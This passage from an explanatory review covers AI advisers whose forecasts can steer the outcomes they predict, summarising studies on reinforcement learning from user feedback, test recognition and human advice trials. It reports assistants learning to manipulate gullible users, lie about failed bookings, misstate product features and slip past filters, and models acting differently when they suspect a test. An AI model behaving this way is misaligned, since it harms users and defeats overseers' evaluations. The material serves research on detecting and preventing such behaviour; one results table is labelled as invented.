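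Ordinary learning almost always passed both tests. The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many learners then sacrificed present rewards for future ones, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each learner still learned only from the present round, but selection favoured those that had made their own situations easier. A developer who tries several versions of an assistant and keeps those with the best match rates could have the same effect.

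Such behaviour is easy to overinterpret. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, a simple learning method, with no selection between learners and no weight on future rewards. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous choice, so when it cooperated, it was usually also collecting the reward for having cooperated in the round before. It credited that reward to its present choice. The agent behaved as if it were investing in the future, but it had only learned a misleading correlation.

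Krueger and colleagues also tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, which they call context swapping. A learner that makes its environment easier then helps the next learner instead of itself. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learning in both tests. In small populations with very frequent replacement, however, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

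They then simulated a news service. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate faster, and users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Some of this extra change could accompany better performance, so they compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused more change than the others, but at low accuracy they caused less. Context swapping, which had worked in the simple tests, did not work well here. The rules of the simulation guaranteed that any recommender would change its users, so the results are evidence about the effect of training methods, not about how easily real readers change.

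### Advisers that compete

Hudson's remedy is to have several advisers forecast the same options and to score each one relative to the others, by subtracting their average score from its own. If one adviser steers the doctors towards a more predictable option, the others' scores improve too, so it gains no advantage. For each option, the doctors believe the most favourable forecast. Suppose one adviser falsely puts the risk with extra care at 91% and another honestly puts it at 20%. The doctors believe the 20% forecast and give the extra care, and the expected penalties are 0.664 for the liar and 0.16 for the honest adviser. After subtraction, the liar loses about 0.5 points and the honest adviser gains the same amount. If both lied, either could gain by switching to the truth.

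Hudson proves that if the advisers share the same knowledge, the person they advise chooses the option she would prefer if she knew the true probabilities. But an adviser that knows more than its rivals could gain by leading her towards options that only it understands. Two advisers with the same misconception would also have no reason to correct each other.

To test the idea, Hudson trained neural networks to forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight possible actions. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences usually chose the action that looked best according to the forecasts. The training rewarded the networks for their effect on that choice as well as for accuracy. This built in an incentive to steer the decision-maker, so the experiment doesn't show whether such an incentive would arise on its own.

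Hudson measured performativity by comparing two kinds of accuracy. One gave more weight to the actions the decision-maker was likely to take, and the other weighted all eight actions equally. Without competition, likelihood-weighted accuracy rose further than under any other method. Equally weighted accuracy rose briefly and then fell sharply, as the networks learned to deter the decision-maker from some actions by misrepresenting them. The decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the point where the two measures diverged. With competition, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision-maker's results continued to improve.

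Another experiment took networks that had already learned to steer and compared three ways of retraining them: removing the reward for influencing the choice, having each network compete against an identical copy of itself, and having it compete against a slightly different version. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the reward. Competing against a slightly different version reduced performativity faster and further than removing the reward, a statistically significant difference. Hudson writes that such training can eliminate learned manipulation, but plots the decline without giving the percentage that remained.

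This is easy to measure in a simulation, where the experimenter knows what would have happened under all eight actions. With real users, we don't know how accurate the forecasts for untaken options are, and measuring that would require assigning some of those options at random.

### Advisers that recognise the test

These small learners could not know they were in an experiment, but a capable language model might. If B stops using alarming language whenever it suspects a test, the experimenter will conclude that it does not steer. The test is also weaker if B recognises only some of the trials. Suppose B would use alarming language in 40% of messages when influence is possible and rewarded, but it recognises three quarters of the tests and uses such language in only 10% of those. The experimenter then observes a rate of 17.5%, and needs about 330 messages per condition, instead of 29, to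 distinguish it from the 10% in the other conditions.

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can recognise tests. They asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from evaluations and which came from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of an AI carrying out tasks than on ordinary chat, so a test based on conversations about careers may be harder to spot.

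A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's output mentioned a possible test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. The true rate of suspicion could be higher, since a model's output may not include everything that affects its answer.

There is also evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test. In the same month, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published tests for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. They altered the models' written reasoning to make the models more or less likely to treat the situation as a test. The models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested than when they did not. In early 2026, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because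 the model mentioned being tested so often in preliminary trials. These studies looked at other kinds of misbehaviour, so they don't show how much a model's recognising a test for steering would distort the results.

One response is to make tests indistinguishable from ordinary use. Experiments with sealed advice already do this, since the adviser writes its forecast before the random draw, but they measure influence, not whether the adviser aims at it. To test for that aim, researchers usually have to tell the adviser whether influence is possible, and an odd remark such as "she will read this only after the outcome is known" may reveal the test.

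Experimenters can make such information look ordinary, because some services already send messages in delayed batches and some users ask about matters that are already settled. They could change only the delivery date in a real conversation, then ask the model to distinguish the altered version from unaltered ones. If it can't, that is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model could deliberately guess badly to hide its ability.

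Researchers can also suppress patterns in the model's internal activity that seem to represent the idea of being in a test. When Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behaved worse on some measures, which suggests that ordinary tests had made its behavior look somewhat better than it was. The method depends on finding the right patterns, and suppressing them may disrupt other things that the model uses to decide how to behave.

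The remaining option is to test the training instead of the finished adviser. A developer could train two copies of B from the same starting point, rewarding one for matches when users see its forecasts and the other only for matches when its forecasts stay sealed, as in the counterfactual oracle. The developer would then randomly assign real users to the copies and compare how each one writes. Neither copy would see anything unusual in these conversations, and any difference beyond chance variation between training runs would come from the difference in reward. The drawback is that some real users would take advice from a copy that had learned to earn reward by influencing them.

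## Experiments on language assistants trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that it more often produces replies like those that earned a high reward. Whether an assistant trained this way gains foresight or influence should depend on what is rewarded and whether users can affect it. Researchers have trained assistants to win users' approval, which an assistant can gain by influencing them, and have trained forecasting models to predict events that the models could not affect. No published experiment seems to have rewarded a language assistant when its users' outcomes matched its advice.

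### Rewarding approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small assistants, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to please simulated users. A second language model played each user and rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. After each round, training made the assistant more likely to write replies like those in the top sixteenth of conversations and less likely to write replies like those in the bottom sixteenth. There were four settings:

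- **Therapy talk.** A user with a problem such as gambling or drinking wants encouragement to carry on.
- **Booking.** The assistant tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool always fails, and the user can't see the failure.
- **Action advice.** A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. If she does, she has a good experience and tends to rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
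- **Political questions.** The user's opinion is clear from the way she asks.

The original assistant behaved well in most of these conversations, but within a few rounds of training it encouraged addictions, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded and agreed with extreme political views. It told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that her plan to take medication from work and sell it was clever. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

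Action advice is closest to the case of a career assistant, because the reward depends partly on what the user does. Training greatly increased the share of simulated users who took the harmful action. The assistant learned to influence them because influence raised its reward, so this counts as steering. But the assistant made no forecasts, so there was no match rate to divide into foresight and influence.

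### Aiming at a few users

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The assistant saw a profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the rest appropriately. This is better evidence of steering than a general change in tone would be, because the assistant encouraged harm only in the users who would reward it.

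The assistant also learned to target gameable users when their profiles did not mention gullibility. In one variant, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the assistant learned to target the gameable users even faster. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing a user as gullible may make the assistant more careful with that user. In another variant, both groups opened with identical messages, so the assistant could tell them apart only by their later messages. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

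Harm to a small group of users is hard to notice. If 2% of users are gameable, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from gameable users. An experiment with sealed advice could miss the harm too. Suppose an assistant's influence raises the match rate by 30 percentage points for gameable users and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is then 0.6 percentage points, and with match rates near 50%, detecting it would take about 109,000 users per group. An experimenter who knew which users were gameable could detect the effect with about 40 of them per group.

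Standard safety tests were little help because training often left the assistants' scores for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) unchanged. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores were no different from those of the original model.

One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm. But they made the assistant look safer on the tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

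The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced harm, but not reliably. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this, although its instructions explained that users could not see errors. In therapy talk, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones. Similarly, if a developer filtered out a career assistant's alarming forecasts, the assistant might learn a gentler way to unsettle people.

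Williams and colleagues also had a trained assistant write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the assistant almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. A developer who looked only for an openly stated wish to manipulate would therefore have missed most cases.

### A follow-up with eleven models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of these settings in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. The main measure was how much more harmfully a model behaved with gameable users than with the others.

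Larger models were safer in therapy talk, where the rank correlation between size and this gap was −0.84, but worse in action advice (0.81) and political questions (0.72).

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the action advice step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Describing the assistant as a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. The pattern came close to the one in therapy talk only after they also stated users' vulnerability openly and removed differences in how the two groups wrote. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning that a user is vulnerable, but they are also better at detecting and exploiting messages in which a user seeks approval.

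Safety training, not size, protected the larger models in therapy conversations. Two models with 7 billion parameters and no safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. A model's initial behaviour was a poor predictor of what it would learn. Three Qwen models started with no gap between the two groups, but the smallest of them, with 4 billion parameters, ended with a larger gap than models less than half its size.

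The training method may also matter. Williams and colleagues picked the 10 best-rated conversations out of 160, so even a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, which gives a model less chance to learn from replies it rarely writes.

These results make it hard to predict whether a particular assistant would learn to steer its users. A developer can't rely on the assistant's size, its behaviour before training or its record in another application. The largest model in the study was also far smaller than today's leading systems.

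### Hearts from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot using reactions from real users. People could attach a heart emoji to replies from the Meta AI chatbot, though only about one message in 1,000 received one. Meta trained a model to predict which replies would get hearts, then combined its predictions with rewards for helpfulness and safety to train a chatbot with 70 billion parameters.

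They randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in how much weight training had given to hearts. Compared with no weight, a moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a high weight raised it by 28%. If the usual rate was 1 heart per 1,000 messages, the high weight added about 0.28 hearts per 1,000 messages.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score from the model that predicted hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. But nobody had trained those versions to raise the score. When Han and colleagues trained a chatbot too hard on the score, it began to end its replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart as they close a friendly conversation, so an affectionate goodbye is an easy way to earn one.

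Because users were assigned at random and the versions differed only in their reward, this trial shows that training on hearts changed how real people reacted. It doesn't show whether the advice was good or what people did with it. Measuring foresight and influence would also require forecasts about users' lives, including some sealed from the users.

### Feedback after the consequences

Approval is a poor reward partly because people usually give it before they know how the advice turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared immediate feedback with feedback given after a simulated outcome. A large language model played the users, and the assistants advised them on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping setting, only the assistant could see the features of the three products, so the user had to ask about them.

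They measured how well each simulated purchase served the user with a utility score, U:

- U = 0 if she buys nothing.
- U = −1 if the product lacks the feature she needs.
- Otherwise, U = lowest price of a suitable product ÷ price she pays.

For example, if she needs an 8K television and pays $1,850 for one when another would have cost $1,500, her utility is 1,500 ÷ 1,850, or 0.81.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. The two training methods are PPO, which rewards new replies as the assistant writes them, and DPO, which uses a fixed set of comparisons.

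| Method | When users gave feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

When the assistant was trained with PPO on immediate feedback, users were almost perfectly satisfied, but their average utility was −0.71, which means that at least 71% of them bought something that lacked the feature they needed. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they did not have. Delaying the feedback made the assistant more truthful and users less satisfied. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility when the assistant gave advice on restaurants and courses.

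Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Participants shopped for products that met a requirement set by the experimenters, and chose which questions to ask a chatbot whose answers had been generated in advance. They rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could also return their purchase, and returns counted as regret.

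| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical for the misleading and honest chatbots, so you couldn't tell the two apart from those ratings, just as you can't tell assistant A from assistant B by an 80% match rate. But the study doesn't measure how much of anyone's accuracy came from foresight and how much from influence. The chatbots described existing products and made no forecasts, and no group shopped without a chatbot.

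### Can the assistant still influence the outcome?

Liang and colleagues explain their results by comparing two ways of valuing a conversation. Immediate feedback depends on how well the user expects her choice to turn out, and the assistant can raise those expectations by exaggerating. Delayed feedback depends on an outcome generated by a "world model", a language model that simulates what happens next. If the world model does not receive the conversation as input, nothing the assistant writes can change the facts used in the simulation, such as whether a television has 8K resolution.

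This argument is sound for facts that the conversation can't change, but the outcome also depends on what the user does next, which the conversation can influence. In the shopping setting, this influence is mostly harmless because the assistant does well by leading users to suitable products. It would be a serious problem if the assistant's reward depended on matches.

Suppose B tells users they will leave their jobs within six months. Employers would lay off 10% of them whatever B wrote. Of the other 90%, a fifth would resign after a mildly worded forecast and half after an alarming one. A world model that had not read the conversation would keep layoffs at 10%, but alarming wording would still raise the match rate from 28% (10 + 18) to 55% (10 + 45).

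The developer could also hide the conversation from the part of the simulation that decides whether the user resigns. This would simulate sealed advice, so alarming words would no longer increase the assistant's reward, but neither would useful advice, because the simulated user could not act on it.

The method leaves two other ways for the assistant to earn undeserved reward. The evaluator sees the conversation as well as the outcome, so a charming assistant might still get a higher rating than it deserves. The assistant can also exploit errors already in the world model, although it can't introduce new ones through what it says. If the world model wrongly treated a cheap brand's televisions as excellent, the assistant would be rewarded for recommending that brand. Using real outcomes would remove the second problem, but the assistant could still earn reward by influencing the user.

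### Training on questions nobody can influence

Some language models have learned to forecast outcomes they had no chance to influence. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The questions already had answers, but the model saw only news headlines from before the date of its forecast. Its reward was the negative Brier score, −(p − y)², for a forecast p and an outcome y.

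They later added 100,000 computer-generated questions and combined seven forecasts for each test question. On 1,265 new questions, the results were as follows, with lower numbers better in both columns:

| Forecaster | Average Brier penalty | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

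Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. None of this gain could have come from influence, because nobody involved in the events saw the forecasts in time to act on them.

The gain could, however, have come from leaks, which would make knowledge of the past look like foresight. To guard against this, Turtel and colleagues gave the model each training question only once, in date order, since repeating a question would have taught it the answer. Every test forecast was dated after the last training question had been settled. They used another model, OpenAI's o3, to find and drop questions with headlines that revealed too much. They also excluded test questions that were not yet due to close. A question like "Will this happen by December?" can be settled early only if the answer is yes, so including the ones already settled would have given away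 the answer.

Several later projects used similar rewards:

- *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 questions. It added a reward for correct answers to the Brier score, because the Brier score alone gave the model little reason to guess on hard questions.
- *Future-as-Label* (2026) trained a model on settled questions and found that its forecasts became more accurate and better calibrated. The tests included 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.
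- *FutureWorld* (2026) trained models on questions that were still open, and rewarded them once the answers were known. Accuracy generally improved over eight days of training.
- *AlphaBet* (2026) rewarded a model for a series of forecasts on the same question. Its proof that better scores mean better forecasts assumes that no information about the outcome leaks to the model early.

Using open questions makes influence possible again. If a system like the one in *FutureWorld* published its forecasts while people could still act on them, the same reward would start to favour forecasts that made themselves come true.

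Hudson warns that a model trained entirely on historical data, where its forecasts cannot affect outcomes, might still choose forecasts for their effects if it were later deployed where it knew it could influence events. Its training would have neither rewarded nor discouraged this. It is also unclear whether a model that forecasts elections well could predict which users will keep their jobs.

### The missing experiment

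The closest experiment to the missing one uses AI agents in place of human users. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) trained advisers according to how well AI agents performed tasks with their help. The agents followed most of the advice, at least in part. One agent benefited most from suggestions about what to search for, and another from advice to answer with the evidence it already had. But the advisers were supposed to influence the agents, and they were rewarded for the agents' success rather than for making forecasts that matched outcomes.

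An experiment on the question itself would take the earlier comparison of two copies trained with different rewards and add an untrained one:

1. Leave the first copy as it is.
2. Train the second on shown episodes, with a reward for each match.
3. Train the third on sealed episodes, with the same reward.
4. Test all three on new users, sealing half of each copy's forecasts at random, as in the experiments on withholding advice.

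These results are invented:

| Copy | Match rate when shown | Match rate when sealed | Influence effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66% | 60% | 6 points |
| Trained on shown episodes | 82% | 61% | 21 points |
| Trained on sealed episodes | 72% | 67% | 5 points |

The copy trained on sealed episodes is the better forecaster, but a developer who looked only at forecasts that users had seen would choose the copy with the 82% record, which is 10 points higher. That copy improved on the base model by 16 points, of which 1 came from foresight and 15 from influence. The copy trained on sealed episodes improved by 6 points, gaining 7 from foresight and losing 1 from influence.

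The two trained copies differ only in what earned the reward, so the 16-point difference in their influence effects (21 − 5) would be evidence of steering, whether deliberate or habitual. The third copy's 5 points are probably a side effect of giving people forecasts at all.

If the second copy's sealed match rate had instead fallen to 55%, that copy would have given up accuracy to make forecasts that were easier to bring about. If all three copies had each had an influence effect of about 6 points and training with shown forecasts had raised foresight, the assistant would have learned to forecast even though influence could also have earned the reward. If the third copy's influence had risen sharply, this might have been because users found its better-informed forecasts more convincing.

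By the method used earlier for sealed advice, detecting the 16-point difference in influence would take about 250 users in each of four groups (shown and sealed forecasts for each of the two copies). Detecting the 6-point difference in foresight between the trained copies would take about 1,000 users with sealed forecasts for each copy. The 1-point changes are far too small to interpret, because confirming the rise from 60% to 61% would take about 37,500 users per group.

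Training involves random choices, so two copies trained with the same reward can turn out differently, and recruiting more users would not remove this variation. If influence effects typically varied by 4 points between such copies, the measured difference between one copy of each kind would typically be off by about 5.7 points. Training three copies of each kind would reduce this error to about 3.3 points.

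Another obstacle is that an assistant would learn very slowly if it had to wait six months for each reward. The experimenter could use forecasts that resolve sooner, such as whether a user will apply for another job this week, but influence over small decisions may be a poor predictor of influence over large ones.

### What simulated users cannot establish

Simulated users would make the experiment fast and cheap, and no real person could lose a job because of it. An experimenter could also run the same simulated user twice, once with the forecast and once without, and so observe both M(1) and M(0), which is impossible with a real user. Apart from chance variation in the simulation, comparing the two runs would show which matches the forecast caused and which it prevented.

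But the simulation's designers decide how easily its users are influenced. Williams and colleagues made 2% of the simulated users gameable to see whether the assistant would find such a small group, not because they had found that 2% of real people are gameable. They also acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. Their results show that an assistant can learn through ordinary training to find and exploit a weakness if one exists, but not how common such weaknesses are in real people or how much a forecast would change what those people do.

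Foresight is even harder to simulate. A simulated employee has no employer, savings or marriage, so an assistant that predicts whether she will resign is only predicting what another language model will write. It may do this unusually well if the two models are similar. In most of their settings, Williams and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct both as the starting point for the assistant and as the model that rated its replies.

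Simulated users' ratings can also be hard to verify. Eshuijs and colleagues rated 150 replies themselves and found that the model they used to measure harm agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. But the model that supplied the users' ratings agreed poorly with another language model. The measurements of harm are therefore fairly trustworthy, but there is much less reason to think that the simulated users' ratings resemble those of real users.

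Real users may also learn to distrust an assistant that keeps misleading them. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) modeled an adviser that learns which messages benefit it and a listener who always responds optimally. When their interests differ, the adviser never settles on a stable way of misleading the listener, and its messages keep changing but remain highly informative. Few real users respond that well, but most of the simulated users described here had only one short conversation with the assistant, so they had no chance to learn to distrust it.

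There is some evidence that the problem extends beyond simulations. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback could lead models to mislead the people who evaluated their answers to factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues expect real users to be easier to manipulate than those evaluators were, because ordinary users reveal a lot about themselves, while an assistant usually has no information about a paid evaluator.

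## Studies of real people taking advice from language assistants

Several research teams have studied real people who took advice from a language assistant, measuring whether they said they followed the advice, how they felt later and how far a conversation changed their minds. None of the teams had the assistant forecast what its users would do, so they couldn't compare forecasts shown to users with sealed ones. But their results show how readily people act on what an assistant tells them, which sets an upper limit on the influence it could have.

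### A British trial of personal advice

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran a trial with 2,302 people chosen to resemble the British population. Luettgau and colleagues asked each person to pick one of three topics (health, careers or relationships) and answer questions about it. They then had each person talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, one of the most popular models at the time.

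The experimenters randomly assigned people to nine conditions. In eight, GPT-4o discussed the person's problem, and its instructions varied in whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for specific and practical suggestions, and whether they included the person's details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, the control, people talked about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later and reported whether they had followed the advice.

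In the advice conditions, 75.6% of people said they had, compared with 59.5% in the control, a difference of about 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22). Giving the model personal information raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two instructions made no reliable difference.

People did not seem more careful when more was at stake. More than 60% said they had followed advice that an automated grader rated as high-stakes, as did 62% of people with the most severe problems. These comparisons were not randomised, because people chose their own problems and partly shaped the advice they got.

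### What "I followed the advice" means

A high rate of reported following, such as the control's 59.5%, is weak evidence that advice changed what people did. The control chatbot had no instructions to give advice, but it still made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, so people had something to follow. A keen walker might have tried a route it suggested, or might have been planning to walk there anyway. Others may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it, a possibility that Luettgau and colleagues raise. The same uncertainty applies to the 75.6%.

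The 16-point gap doesn't measure how many people acted because of the advice either. Control users also received suggestions, so the gap leaves out whatever influence those had. The two groups also received different kinds of advice. Trying a new recipe is easier than confronting a manager, so the gap might have been larger if the advice had been equally demanding.

An experimenter could hide half of the suggestions, such as "talk to your manager about your workload", and later ask everyone whether they had talked to their manager, without mentioning the advice. A control group without this question would not solve the problem, because people can't say whether they followed advice they never got. If 76% of the people who saw the suggestion had talked to their manager, and 50% of those who didn't see it had, the suggestion would have led a net 26 in every 100 people to do so.

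The effect of personal information is easier to interpret, because both groups discussed personal problems and answered the same question afterwards, but it still has two possible explanations. A model given details of a user's circumstances may give more convincing or practical advice, which would be influence. It may also better predict what the user already intends to do, which would be foresight. Either would make more people say they had followed the advice.

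People were more likely to follow advice they had rated as surprising, which suggests that they were not just doing what they had already planned. However, this is only a correlation, and people who enjoy new ideas may be both easier to surprise and more willing to act.

### Why the well-being results can't be divided by uptake

Luettgau and colleagues combined several questionnaires into one well-being score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem with GPT-4o scored 0.09 lower than the control group, who had discussed a hobby, relative to where each group had started. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 (95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher), so the trial found no lasting difference between the groups. In every condition, about 6–8% of people developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety.

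People who said they had followed advice about a personal problem improved by 0.11 more than those who hadn't. In the control group, which received tips about hobbies, the gap was 0.17. Following hobby tips seems unlikely to do more good than solving a personal problem, so selection bias is a better explanation for these gaps. For example, people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

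An analyst might try to estimate the effect of following advice by dividing the difference in well-being by the difference in uptake, as in an encouragement design. This gives −0.02 ÷ 0.16, or about −0.12, which would mean that following AI advice makes people slightly less happy.

But the exclusion restriction fails, because talking about a problem lowered people's well-being before they had time to follow any advice. Following advice also means different things in the two groups. Someone who would try a new recipe might ignore advice about her marriage, so the 16 points don't measure a change in any single behaviour.

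Giving the model personal information raised well-being at the follow-up by 0.05 and uptake by 4.1 percentage points. Dividing the first effect by the second puts the effect of following advice at about 1.2, which is even less believable. That is 11 times the gap in well-being between followers and non-followers, which selection has probably already inflated. Talking to a model that had personal information about them probably helped people in ways that didn't depend on following its advice.

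The trial's setting was also unusually safe, because a second model screened GPT-4o's replies and replaced the harmful ones, which made up about 0.09% of the total. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one harmful reply. Each person had only one conversation, so the trial provides little evidence about people who consult an assistant every day.

A trial like this could measure both foresight and influence if the assistant also used the questionnaire to forecast something each person would or wouldn't do in the next three weeks, and the experimenters sealed half of the forecasts and showed people the rest. If about half of the forecasts matched what people did, a trial with the 2,190 people who completed both sessions would have an 80% chance of detecting an influence effect of 6 percentage points.

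### Advice over several days

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model kept no information between sessions, another received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third received a summary of a survey the person had filled in beforehand.

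Over the five days, people changed their views of how competent and useful the model was and how close they felt to it, mainly because of repeated use rather than personalisation. But personalisation affected how people shared information and how receptive they were to advice. Since every group talked to a model, some of the change over time could come from answering the same survey questions each day.

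To test for overreliance, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to suggest unusual uses for a household item after the last conversation, and told them that their bonus depended partly on the suggestions being plausible. The AI offered some impossible uses, and the experimenters checked whether participants accepted them. This task is useful because the experimenters know which suggestions are bad, but someone who accepts an impossible use for a household item might still ignore advice about a major decision, such as leaving a spouse.

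These results suggest that a trial of first conversations could be a poor guide to an adviser's influence on regular users. An experimenter who randomly seals forecasts could check this by measuring influence separately for new and experienced users.

### Believing that an AI has predicted you

People may also change their behaviour because they think an AI has predicted it, even if nobody tells them the prediction. *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with Newcomb's paradox.

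Participants saw two boxes. Box A held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. They could take both boxes or only Box B. The experimenters said that an AI had predicted their choice, and that Box B contained the $3 only if the AI had predicted that they would take Box B alone. No AI had actually made a prediction. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes would always pay $1 more. In the comparison group, a random device determined what was in Box B.

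| Share who took only Box B | Told that an AI had predicted them | Told that the contents were random |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 41.0% | 26.0% |
| Second study, no interaction first | 45.0% | 15.3% |
| Second study, brief interaction first | 42.0% | 15.3% |

The four studies had 1,305 participants, of whom 801 took part in these two. Combining the two gives an odds ratio of 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The share of people who gave up the dollar rose from about 18% to about 43%, so the odds (the share who did divided by the share who didn't) rose from about 0.22 to 0.75. The share rose by a smaller factor than the odds.

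Participants thought on average that the AI would be right about 62% of the time. That is too low to justify taking only Box B by the argument some philosophers give, that the choice is evidence of what the predictor did. By that reasoning, someone who believed the 62% figure would expect 0.62 × 3 = $1.86 from Box B alone and 1 + 0.38 × 3 = $2.14 from both. The argument favours Box B alone only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also wanted to act consistently with what they expected themselves to do.

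Human experts' predictions also have this effect. In a third study, people imagined similar choices in everyday situations, such as a job interview. They chose the equivalent of Box B alone in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one and 36.6% when a human expert had.

In the fourth study, people made the choice five times and saw the supposed prediction after each round. For 101 of them, the prediction was always "both boxes". It matched 48.5% of choices at first and 69.3% by the last round, but the predictor had not changed, so the increase did not come from better foresight. Naito and Shirado call this pattern self-fulfilling. A simpler explanation is that people kept finding Box B empty and learned to take the sure dollar.

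Belief in the predictor had also made that record worse to begin with. When people in the second study thought the contents were random, 84.7% took both boxes, so a forecast of "both boxes" for everyone would have been right 84.7% of the time. The same forecast was right only 48.5% of the time at first among people who believed in the AI. (The two figures come from different studies, so the difference is approximate.)

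This matters for experiments with sealed advice. If the experimenter tells everyone that some forecasts will be held back, users in both groups know that an AI has made a forecast about them. Comparing the groups shows the effect of hearing the forecast but misses any effect of knowing that one exists. Adding a group that doesn't know about the forecasts would reveal that effect. It may be much smaller for ordinary advice, since participants in this study believed that the prediction had decided how much money they could win.

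### Advice that takes the user's side

In March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* that chatbots tend to agree with people who ask for personal advice. The chatbots often did so even when people described harmful or illegal behaviour (HealthDay, *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?*, 2026).

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of this research, compares people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model and people who used a model that agreed less readily. The sycophantic model left people less willing to repair the conflict, but they trusted it more, thought its answers were better and were more likely to say they would use it again. Its answers mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain why people were less willing to make peace.

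This effect could help make an adviser's forecasts come true. Suppose a user complains about a friend, and the assistant takes the user's side and says that the friendship is probably over. If the user then doesn't apologise, the friendship may end as forecast. However, the experiments measured what people intended to do, and some who didn't plan to apologise may have done so later.

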